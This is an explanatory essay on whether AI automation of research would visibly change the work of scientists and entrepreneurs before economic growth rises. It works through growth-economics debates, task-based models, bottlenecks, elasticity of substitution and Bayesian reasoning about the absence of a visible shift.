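# Would AI automation of research visibly change how scientists and entrepreneurs work?

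## What is the claim, and what would count as a visible shift?

Automation of research means that artificial intelligence (AI) does the work that scientists and inventors do today, from reading the literature to planning experiments and writing up results. Some economists and AI researchers expect it to transform the economy, because new ideas drive long-run growth and AI systems, unlike scientists, can multiply as fast as someone pays for the computers that run them. AI that raises economic growth about as much as the Industrial Revolution did is often called "transformative AI". If these economists and researchers are right, scientists and entrepreneurs, who find new ideas and bring them to market, should come to work differently. How differently is less clear, as is whether anyone could see the change before the economic effect arrives.

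A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns by predicting the next word across a wide variety of text, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. After training, it can answer questions, write prose and write code when instructed. An agent is a system, usually with an LLM at its core, that pursues a given goal over many steps with little human input. It plans, uses tools such as databases and computer code, and corrects some of its own errors, whereas a simple chatbot only answers queries.

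A cell biology group might have six people. A doctoral student reads papers, a postdoctoral researcher writes code to analyse microscope images, the head of the group writes grant proposals, and most of them spend part of the week at the laboratory bench. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes researchers who already hand much of this desk work to agents, including literature searches, data curation, analyses and grant proposals. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist whom the company interviewed, expects the working day to start with a review of the experiments and analyses that agents ran overnight. In a group that worked this way, the student would no longer read forty papers to find the three that matter, and the postdoctoral researcher would check an analysis instead of writing it, but the cells would take as long to grow as before. Google DeepMind develops such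 agents and has an interest in this account, but it also acknowledges that agents make hypotheses easy to produce while testing them stays slow and expensive.

### Three claims in one

The idea that automation would visibly change research can carry three separate claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The most modest version of the claim is about research practice, meaning which tasks researchers do, with whom, with what tools and on which questions. Automating research with AI will change practice almost by definition, since someone whose task a machine takes over must do something else. People can still disagree about how much it will change. A 2026 essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, compares the coming disruption for scientists to what mass production did to artisan fabric makers, and predicts new ways of publishing, funding and promotion as well as the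 loss of some jobs. Someone else could agree that AI will automate many research tasks but expect far less upheaval, because they think researchers will move to the tasks that remain.

A stronger claim is that the change in practice would show before growth rises. Michael Webb, an economist, made a general version of this claim in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss, lower incomes* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023). He likened economic statistics to a rear-view mirror and expected any really big change to turn up "in many other places" first, though he did not specify laboratories or start-ups. The claim could also be false. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* considers a path on which AI changes the world rather little until extremely advanced agents exist, because progress toward them is too fast for other powerful uses to develop and spread first.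 On that path, most laboratories would look ordinary until late, except possibly those inside AI companies.

The boldest claim is that automation is not near because no change in practice is visible now. This follows only if practice changes before growth does, the gap between the two is long, and practice really is unchanged today. An unchanged laboratory is good evidence for the sceptic if practice changes twenty years ahead of growth, but very little evidence if it changes six months ahead.

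### The debate on explosive growth

These claims come from an argument about whether AI could cause explosive growth, meaning economic growth about ten times the rate of the past century, sustained for years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely it was that gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. He wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to know how far off transformative AI was. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80% chance that AI that drives growth of 20 to 30% a year would exist by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such a high estimate.

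The historical evidence is mixed. Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Over 10,000 years, however, growth of the world economy has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Davidson's preferred explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could substitute for human workers would restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

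Few economists had forecast explosive growth. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson consulted, the experts' mean forecast for growth per person was 2.1% a year to 2100, and every expert thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey gave them no information about advanced AI and did not ask about explosive growth, so their answers are weak evidence about what would happen if such AI arrived.

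One objection Davidson lists is that no subsector of the economy shows explosive growth, which bears directly on visible change. If the whole economy were soon to grow by 30% a year, some part of it with room to expand should already be growing that fast, just as manufacturing grew rapidly before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected national output. The economist William Nordhaus had run seven tests for signs of explosive growth in US data. Five gave evidence against it. The other two showed trends toward it, but these were so slow that a simple extrapolation put explosive growth around 2100.

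Davidson partly agreed. He accepted that signs should appear before explosive growth registers in any country's GDP. Their absence lowered his estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2040, but hardly changed his estimate for the second half of the century. He said he did not know how early the signs would come, what they would look like, or whether the rapid growth of machine learning was already one of them. He roughly ranked possible signs from least to most warning: total output, broad measures such as productivity and wages, figures for the information technology sector, and the economic value of machine learning itself. He did not include researchers' working habits, but they would plausibly be among the earlier signs, because AI has to take over some of the research before its discoveries can raise output.

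In *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, estimated how likely advanced AI would be to cause explosive economic growth. They defined this as growth at ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. They assumed AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, including running companies and designing experiments, which was far beyond the systems of that year. Given such AI, Besiroglu thought explosive growth was 65% likely. Clancy said 10 to 20%, with most of that near the low end of what counts as explosive. He noted that even at the low end, 20% a year, a decade would bring about ninety years of ordinary progress, enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships.

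Clancy agreed that standard growth models point toward acceleration, but he distrusted them so far outside historical experience. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI, such as licensing rules, clinical trials, crops that need a season to grow, and students who prefer a human teacher. Besiroglu replied that the potential gains would give people strong reasons to remove such obstacles, and that many slow experiments could run at the same time. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's work, had raised a worry close to Clancy's. He argued that the better a technology gets, the more people struggle with whatever it does not do, according to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

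Besiroglu also argued that automation could move fast once it got going, because the computation used to train AI systems had risen roughly 100-million-fold in a decade. Clancy remarked in passing that this rise had not sped up economic growth so far. The figure is doubtful, since Besiroglu gave a doubling time of six months, and twenty doublings in ten years come to about a million-fold. Clancy's point holds at either figure, but it is limited. Growth did not respond to the increase in training computation while AI still performed few of the economy's tasks, and Besiroglu's forecast was about a world in which AI performs most of them.

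By the end of the exchange, Besiroglu recommended a range of 25 to 75%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds at about even, but that figure also includes the chance that widespread automation happens at all. Davidson's estimate also combines both probabilities. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance of explosive growth if it does at more than one third, which gives an overall chance of more than 10%.

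| Who | Event | Condition | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Growth above 30% a year by 2100 | None | Above 10%; about 30% elsewhere in the same work |
| Davidson | Explosive growth | AI can replace human workers | Above one third |
| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | Tenfold growth for a decade | AI can do most or all human tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | Tenfold growth for a decade | AI can do most or all human tasks | 10 to 20% |
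| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by 2100 | None | About even |

Writers sometimes mix up the rows. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite Davidson's 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but his text doesn't include that condition.

Argument alone has not closed the gap between these numbers. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that he could go on naming bottlenecks and Davidson could go on dismissing them, with no agreed fact to settle the matter, which is a good reason to look at what people actually do. The expectation that a change would show among scientists and entrepreneurs is an inference from this debate rather than any particular author's claim, but it draws on ideas in published work. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky centred his forecasts on AI that can automate scientific advance and asked how anyone would know it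 was coming. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy divided innovation into science, engineering and entrepreneurship, and described the entrepreneur's part as turning discoveries into social value. If AI takes over all three, an obvious place to look for the change is in how the people who do this work spend their weeks.

### Adoption, assistance, automation and a visible shift

One possible measure is *adoption*, the share of people who use AI at all, for any purpose. A biologist who has a chatbot polish one email is an adopter, and so is a founder who asks it to suggest a company name, so adoption can be nearly universal while the working week stays as it was. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes a related distinction between adoption, the choice to use a product, and diffusion, the changes in processes, organisations, laws and norms that support its use.

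*Assistance* means that AI makes a person faster or better at a task that the person still performs. For example, a biologist writes her own image-analysis script and an LLM finds a bug in it, or a founder drafts his pitch to investors and asks an LLM to criticize it before he sends it.

With *automation*, AI does a task from start to finish, and people move to other tasks or only check the result. The biologist describes the analysis she wants in the evening and inspects the finished figures the next morning. The founder leaves routine customer requests to an agent and later reads a sample of its replies. The word refers to what AI does in practice, which can lag far behind what it could do. According to Webb, the automatic telephone exchange dates from 1892, but the number of human operators peaked in 1920, and the last of them worked until about 1980.

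A *visible shift* is a change in research practice or company building that can be distinguished in data from the trend before AI. An anecdote about one biologist's free Wednesday would not be enough. It would be a visible shift if biologists had reported ten hours of data analysis a week for a decade, and the figure fell to four within two years of the arrival of capable agents. For founders, the sign might be a sharp drop in the hours they spend interviewing candidates for their companies' first jobs, after those hours had held steady across many cohorts of new companies.

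The comparison with the earlier trend matters because research practice was changing long before LLMs. Clancy lists word processors that took over typesetting, statistical packages that replaced calculation by hand, and search engines that saved scientists trips to the library. All of these changed how scientists spent their time, while economic growth stayed steady or slowed.

AI assistance on a large enough scale could produce a visible shift without automation. A shift could also happen without faster progress. The cell biology group, for example, could generate twice as many hypotheses and still test the same number. Some sceptics expect a shift. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* predicts that AI will raise productivity and change habits much as the internet did, but argues that many hurdles must be overcome before growth could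 accelerate. On that view, laboratories and start-ups could change a great deal, in ways any survey would detect, even though explosive growth might never come.

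## Why would automating research tasks change what researchers and founders do?

If an agent takes over image analysis in the cell biology group, the postdoctoral researcher who used to write that code needs something else to do. Economists have a simple way to work out what that might be and whether the group would get results faster. They treat research as a list of tasks, assume machines take over some of them, and determine which tasks people would move to.

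*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) sets out the model that later writers keep returning to. In Clancy's retelling, which covers only invention, inventors have to complete every task and can't make up for a missing one by doing more of another. Clancy compares this to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished.

### A hundred tasks and a hundred researchers

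Suppose a discovery requires 100 tasks, each task is a year's work for one person, and 100 researchers do one task each. They all finish after twelve months. Now AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does them almost instantly. If the 50 displaced researchers can't do anything else, the discovery still takes twelve months, because the other 50 work at the same speed. If the displaced researchers retrain, two people share each remaining task and the discovery takes six months. If AI does 90 tasks and the displaced researchers retrain, ten people share each of the remaining ten, and the discovery takes about five weeks.

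All the time saved in this example comes from people who change what they do. A laboratory that bought agents and left everyone's job as it was would complete no more discoveries a year than before. (If the tasks ran one after another, a single project would finish sooner even without retraining, but the slowest people would still set the number of projects per year, as on an assembly line.)

The example assumes retraining works better than it would in practice. Ten people rarely finish a task in a tenth of the time, and a programmer does not become a good bench scientist in a week. Some tasks also take the same time however many people join them. If one of the hundred tasks is growing a cell culture for four months, automating 90 tasks cuts the time to the discovery to four months instead of five weeks, and most of the retrained researchers end up waiting. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on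 "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, makes the same point about experiments in general. If an AI system needed a particle accelerator bigger than the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to decide between its theories, the answer would take years. A laboratory can grow many cultures side by side, which produces more results a year but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot do and that must be done for the project to finish. In the hundred-task example, automation pushes people toward the bottleneck tasks, and the project then moves only as fast as the slowest one.

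### Why practice can keep changing while growth stays level

New ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy observed that the United States spends far more on research and development than it did a century ago, yet growth has stayed near 2% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) makes the full case by comparing research effort with the growth it yields. Growth economists now build such estimates into their models. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value from the 2020 paper under which research effort must grow by 3% for every 1% growth in the stock of ideas to keep percentage growth constant, so doubling the stock means eight times the effort is needed. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The evidence is also indirect,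 because research that had become badly organised would also take more effort for the same growth.

Suppose that each year AI takes over 1% of the tasks people still do, while each remaining task takes 1% more work. After fifty years the hundred researchers share about 60 tasks, so each task has roughly two-thirds more people on it. Each task also needs roughly two-thirds more work, so a discovery still takes twelve months. AI does the other forty or so tasks, and many researchers do different work from their predecessors, but the growth rate is the same as at the start.

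This balance depends on AI taking over a constant share of the remaining tasks. If it instead took over one of the original hundred tasks each year, 50 would be left after fifty years, and a discovery would take about ten months. Each additional task would be a larger share of those remaining, so progress would accelerate.

In the fuller version of the model that Clancy works through, growth depends on how fast machines take over tasks, and hardly at all on how many they already do. The number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, so the labour available for each remaining task grows by about 3% a year and doubles in 23 years. Inventors need that doubling to reach the next level of technology, so they reach a new level every 23 years whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. If machines took over 6.3% of the remaining tasks each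 year, the same arithmetic shows that the interval would fall to about ten years and stay constant.

Complete automation is the exception, because once machines do everything, the number of inventors no longer depends on how many children people have. In Clancy's example, each step up in technology lets the economy build ten times as many machine inventors but only doubles the work required for the next step. Each step therefore takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first takes a century, the second takes twenty years and the third takes four.

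Some evidence suggests that the steady version describes the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. People's work changed enormously over that period, but growth did not rise sharply. The estimate is shaky because they obtained it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks and judge when machines had taken over each, a step they call "heroic". They also find that capital has become more productive at its tasks faster than people have at theirs, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1.

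Researchers have handed tasks to machines for decades, and if they continue at the old pace, growth stays steady. For growth to accelerate, they must hand over tasks faster than they did in the computer age, which would visibly change how they work. But that change would not prove that acceleration was coming. Displaced researchers might not move to the tasks that still limit progress, those tasks might consist mostly of waiting, or ideas might become harder to find at a faster rate than before.

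On the path that Forethought considers, the change might appear only inside AI companies until late, so a survey of university scientists would miss it.

### Half the tasks, infinitely well

The model so far assumes that no task can substitute for another, which Clancy considers probably its most critical assumption. Suppose AI can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If a laboratory could make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, a shortage of people to run experiments would not matter much. In Clancy's own view, the assumption holds for a large part of innovation.

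The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, more of one input doesn't make up for any loss of the other, as in the hundred-task example. Between zero and one, extra analysis makes up for some missing experiments, but no amount can replace experiments altogether. At one or above, enough of the plentiful input can always make up for the scarce one.

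Benjamin Jones and Davidson reached different estimates of how much bottlenecks matter, possibly because they assumed different elasticities of substitution between tasks. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks in the economy with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple with a standard elasticity of 2/3. Jones had mentioned "the usual bottleneck parameter" without giving its value, so they may never have disagreed about the method.

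The usual formula for such calculations assumes that the elasticity stays constant, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain its properties. Let *a* be the output of the tasks AI takes over and *h* the output of the tasks people keep, and give the two halves equal weight. Total output is then

Y = (½·a^r + ½·h^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At the start, *a* and *h* both equal 1, so total output is also 1. Now let *a* grow without limit. When σ is below one, *r* is negative, so a^r shrinks to zero and drops out of the sum. What remains is (½)^(1/r), which is the same as 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

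If σ is 2/3, *r* is −½ and output quadruples, which is Davidson's figure. If σ is 1/2, *r* is −1 and output doubles. Jones's 50% gain requires a σ of about 0.37. The two economists therefore differed by at most about 0.3 on one parameter, which was enough to separate a good decade (a 50% gain) from an economic upheaval (a quadrupling).

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2, making AI ten times as productive as people at half the tasks multiplies output by 1.8, while infinitely productive AI at those tasks would only double it. Once AI is ten times as productive, further gains therefore depend almost entirely on the half that people still do.

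Jones and Davidson left the retraining in the hundred-task example out of their use of the formula. They held *h* at 1, as if the people who used to do the automated half of the tasks stopped working. If those people moved to the other half, they would double the labour there and so double total output again. The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level, assuming that labour is the only input to the human tasks.

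| Elasticity | AI does half, people don't move | AI does half, people move | AI does three quarters, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the hundred tasks) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 0.37 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |

Spread over ten years, Jones's 50% increase comes to about 4% growth a year and Davidson's fourfold rise to about 15%. Growth of 20% a year, the low end of explosive growth, would raise output sixfold in a decade. With Davidson's own elasticity, output therefore grows that fast only if people move to the remaining tasks. He agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but thought that by then a growing population of AI systems might have turned to something else people value, such as research into much longer lives.

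The last column can be used to check Besiroglu's claim to Clancy that automation could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. The formula gives a 16-fold increase at an elasticity of 1/2 and a 64-fold increase at 2/3, so he is about right. At 0.3 it gives a sevenfold increase, which is very large but less than he claimed.

The low values have some support. Jones and Tonetti cite an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour from a review of many studies, and more recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, and settle on 0.3. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This should happen if people can't easily substitute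 computing for everything else they need. But none of these figures comes from a laboratory, and the elasticity between data analysis and experiments, for example, could be higher or lower than the economy-wide one.

Besiroglu's point about the rewards for removing obstacles also fits the task model, because the task that limits overall progress becomes the most valuable one to automate. He added that a stubborn bottleneck would delay growth, and that removing it would release the gains it had held back, making output jump. Clancy replied that investors have always had this incentive, and that a century of it has not raised the growth rate. If Besiroglu is right, laboratories could change a great deal during a long period of flat growth before explosive growth begins.

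### Who does the tasks that remain?

The hundred researchers were interchangeable, but real laboratories have specialists. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, distinguish scientists who are expert users of AI from ordinary scientists. They expect better AI to raise scientific output more when a larger share of scientists are experts. They divide research into four stages (finding a question, generating an idea, designing something to test, and testing it) and multiply a team's productivity at each stage to get its overall productivity. Doubling productivity at any one stage therefore doubles the total, which makes their model less rigid than the hundred-task model. People still have plenty to do in their model, because they assume that AI will struggle with human judgement for roughly the next ten years, especially where data are scarce.

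AI can change who does a task without automating it, by assisting the people who perform it. It may let people without special training do work that once needed a specialist (*task opening*), or make expert users so much better at a task that everyone else stops doing it (*task closing*).

Under task opening, the doctoral student who runs the cell biology group's experiments also analyses the data, using an LLM to write the statistical code. The group has less reason to hire a statistician, so when it has a vacancy it looks for someone who is skilled at bench work or good at judging which experiments are worth doing. A project that needed three people may need two, because it requires fewer specialists. Each person does more kinds of work in a week and spends less time waiting for colleagues' results.

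Under task closing, the same group gives all its analysis to one postdoctoral researcher skilled at directing agents. When hiring, groups instead compete for the few people with this skill and offer fewer posts to those who can do only routine analysis. The effect on team size is uncertain, because a project gains a specialist but no longer needs several people to each do a little analysis, and one expert may serve five projects at once. The expert spends most of the week on this one task, while everyone else gains several hours for bench work.

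These effects could easily offset each other. Task opening raises the hours a typical biologist spends on data analysis and task closing lowers them, so a field's average might not change even if nearly every group had reorganised its work. Data on who did what within a team would show the change.

Whichever effect wins, time and money should move toward the work that AI improves least. Trammell and Korinek describe the general rule, often named after the economist William Baumol. When inputs that need each other improve at different speeds, growth slows to the pace of the slowest one, and that input's share of the total rises toward 100%. If analysis becomes nearly free, the cell biology group will spend most of its budget on cultures, reagents and people who can handle them. Similarly, Jones notes that a single combine harvester in Illinois brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve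 hours in 2018, while agriculture has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent.

Some of the remaining work is intellectual. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If that remains true, senior scientists will probably spend more of their week choosing between projects, and a group that can generate a hundred plausible hypotheses in a morning will need to be much better at deciding which to discard.

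### What would change for founders?

In the abstract of a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation in growth but may not cause one by itself, whereas fully automating production would raise growth dramatically. Someone still has to turn a discovery into a product people can buy. Clancy expects that even if AI could do most mental tasks, innovation would be only partly automated as long as people did the physical and entrepreneurial work.

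A founder's hundred tasks might include writing software, keeping the books, interviewing customers, raising money and applying for permits. The same arithmetic applies as in a laboratory, except that a two-person company has no displaced staff to retrain. The founders shift their own hours to other tasks, and part of the saving comes from hiring fewer people. If a founder no longer needs three programmers in the first year, an outsider may assume the company can't afford them.

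Other people also control many of the founder's bottlenecks. Suppose a start-up needs twelve months to build a medical device and nine months to get a permit, and can do both at once. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the company still has to wait for the permit, so it launches three months earlier, not eleven. Hiring more staff would not make the regulator work faster. The founders would probably spend the eight months between finishing the device and being allowed to sell it looking for customers and investors.

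Unlike waiting for a cell culture, finding customers and capital can get harder when AI makes products cheap to build, because every competitor can build them cheaply too. More companies then compete for the same buyers and investors. Aghion and colleagues mention that AI could make it easier for firms to learn from and imitate one another, which spreads knowledge but also lets them take business from each other. The number of new products could therefore rise steeply while the typical founder finds it harder to sell one.

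Some people will also have reasons to keep new companies out. Benjamin Jones expects owners of old equipment and workers whose skills lose value, likely including doctors and lawyers, to try to block the technologies that replace them. Davidson thought that AI could do most of the work in such professions while a qualified person gave legal approval, and that places with looser rules would prosper until others copied them. If he is right, a medical start-up might employ very few doctors, who would spend most of their time checking and approving the AI's work.

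The task model predicts that founders will spend less time building and more time selling, negotiating and dealing with regulators. Jones and Tonetti include negotiating a delicate business deal among the tasks that people seem likely to perform for at least several decades. The model's prediction about company size is less clear. A firm can stay small if AI does its programming, but if its main constraint is finding customers, it may spend the savings on a sales team.

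### The growth models of 2026

Two recent studies replace the hundred tasks with full models of the economy and reach very different figures. In the Jones and Tonetti model, automation produces more ideas, and more ideas lead to more automation, with the elasticity between tasks set at 0.3. In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether AI can eventually do every task or must leave 3% to people makes no noticeable difference for the next 75 years.

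In their other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential task. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

These numbers come from a March 2026 draft and are provisional. Agrawal and colleagues, writing earlier that month, quote a 19% gain after forty years, which had become 13% in the later draft. Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth*, describes a fastest scenario that reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones allows for.

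The model also can't show whether scientists would change their habits before anyone else. In the model, ideas are made from the same goods and services that the rest of the economy produces, so research is automated at exactly the same pace as everything else.

Davidson, now writing with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, treats research sectors separately. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13% of tasks, if it does so equally in every sector. The low figure rests on an elasticity of one, at which bottlenecks can't hold back output, and they acknowledge that they expect real bottlenecks to matter. (Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

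In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), the paper behind that summary, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate a case where AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks elsewhere. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is close to Clancy's point that the pace of automation matters more than its extent.

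They also find that the effect on growth depends heavily on whose work AI takes over. Research on computer hardware has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other research, and better hardware makes it cheaper to run more AI. They estimate that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

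## If no shift can be seen, how much does that tell us?

Suppose a survey finds that cell biology groups work much as they did in 2020, and a sceptic concludes that AI won't automate research any time soon. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strongly the survey supports that conclusion.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone starts out 30% confident that AI will automate most research within ten years. If it will, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a visible shift in research practice would have appeared by now. If it won't, she puts that chance at 30%, because AI assistance alone could produce a shift.

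In 1,000 hypothetical worlds that match her beliefs, automation is near in 300, and 60 of those show no shift yet. It is not near in the other 700, and 490 of those show no shift. Since she sees no shift, she must be in one of these 550 worlds, and automation is near in only 60 of them. Her confidence that automation is near should therefore fall from 30% to about 11%.

Now suppose she learns that laboratories take years to reorganise, and she lowers the 0.8 to 0.5. Automation is then near in 150 of the 640 worlds without a shift, so her confidence falls only to about 23%. The same survey now cuts her confidence by less than a quarter instead of almost two-thirds.

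She would learn even less from widespread adoption. She would expect most scientists to use AI for something whether or not it was about to take over their work, so she might give adoption a probability of 0.95 if automation is near and 0.9 if it isn't. Seeing widespread adoption would then raise her confidence that automation is near from 30% to about 31%.

| What she looks for | Probability if automation is near | Probability if it isn't | Her confidence if she finds it | Her confidence if she doesn't |
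|---|---|---|---|---|
| A visible shift | 0.8 | 0.3 | 53% | 11% |
| A visible shift, with long lags | 0.5 | 0.3 | 42% | 23% |
| Widespread adoption | 0.95 | 0.9 | 31% | 18% |

Further surveys that find no shift add little to the first. If slow reorganisation hid the shift from one survey, it probably hid it from the next one too. Applying the rule twice with the original numbers would therefore overstate the evidence, taking her from 30% to about 3%. Survey quality also matters, because a survey that measures only whether people use AI could miss a complete change in how they spend their hours.

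### Reasons a shift could come late

Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. At first, many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electrification did not noticeably raise manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s.

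A laboratory that gives everyone a chatbot but leaves their jobs unchanged is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. It has adopted the technology, but a survey of its working week would show little change. If most laboratories are at this stage, the lack of a visible shift is weak evidence of what will happen once they reorganise.

LLMs have spread faster than electric motors, partly because a laboratory can use them without new wiring or a new building. In a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil recalled that in November 2023 he had expected the leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. About a year and a half later, he thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029. He thought this surprise was more informative than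 the models' progress in mathematics because revenue is a more objective measure.

But revenue shows how quickly people pay for AI, and reorganising work around it may take much longer. Grants fix budgets for years, people need time to learn new skills, and established teams tend to keep their habits. Factories took forty years. If laboratories took only ten, starting when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they would finish around 2032. After four years, some laboratories should look different, but the average one might not. For a survey of all scientists, 0.5 is therefore easier to defend than 0.8.

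The second possible cause of delay is the productivity J-curve, a term from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Suppose the cell biology group spends a fifth of its time for a year learning to direct agents, rewriting its protocols and finding out which results it can trust. It publishes fewer papers that year, so its measured productivity falls, even though it is building valuable skills and methods. Later it publishes more without repeating that work. A graph of its measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J.

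The J-curve is a good explanation for flat productivity figures but a poor one for unchanged working weeks. A group that spends a fifth of its time retraining has already changed how it works, and a survey of working hours could detect that. The rapid spread of LLMs makes detection more likely, since many groups would be retraining in the same few years.

Besiroglu points out that growth could jump once AI removes the last bottlenecks. Researchers' work would change before that jump, rather than suddenly along with it, because they would already have moved to the last tasks that AI could not yet do.

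For practice to change suddenly as well, AI would have to take over many tasks at about the same time. Besiroglu gave a reason to expect this in his piece with Clancy. Past machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, he argued, whereas AI that can do anything a person can do could take over large numbers of tasks at once. The way companies distribute LLMs gives his argument some support, since a laboratory that already uses an agent can get a better one overnight without installing anything.

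His own timetable is less sudden, however. He expected computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades. Even if that took only one decade, surveys would have time to detect the change. Clancy added that an AI system may have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice does, because the work produces training data only at that pace. Even if better models became available everywhere at once, they could still take years to learn how a particular laboratory handles its cells.

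### Reasons a shift could come early

People can respond to automation before it arrives. A doctoral student who expects agents to analyse images by the time she graduates may spend her training on bench work instead. A founder may decide not to build a product he expects the next model to make worthless. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin observed that people in San Francisco are already moving tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they believe another industrial revolution is coming soon.

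This kind of anticipation makes the lack of a shift stronger evidence that automation isn't near, but it also makes a visible shift weaker evidence that it is, because people can change careers in expectation of automation that never comes. In the worked example, suppose anticipation raises the probability of a visible shift to 0.9 if automation is near and to 0.5 if it isn't. Seeing no shift would then lower the probability that automation is near from 30% to about 8%, while seeing one would raise it only to 44%, compared with 53% under the earlier assumptions.

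Economists can track saving, which is a form of anticipation, daily through interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, when they also have more reason to borrow now, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so lenders can charge more interest.

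The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + γg

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. The term ρ covers people's impatience, along with any yearly risk that they won't be alive to spend the money, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its appeal as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which is Chow and colleagues' threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%.

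They prefer interest rates to share prices because hopes and fears about AI push share prices in different directions. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise companies' future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them.

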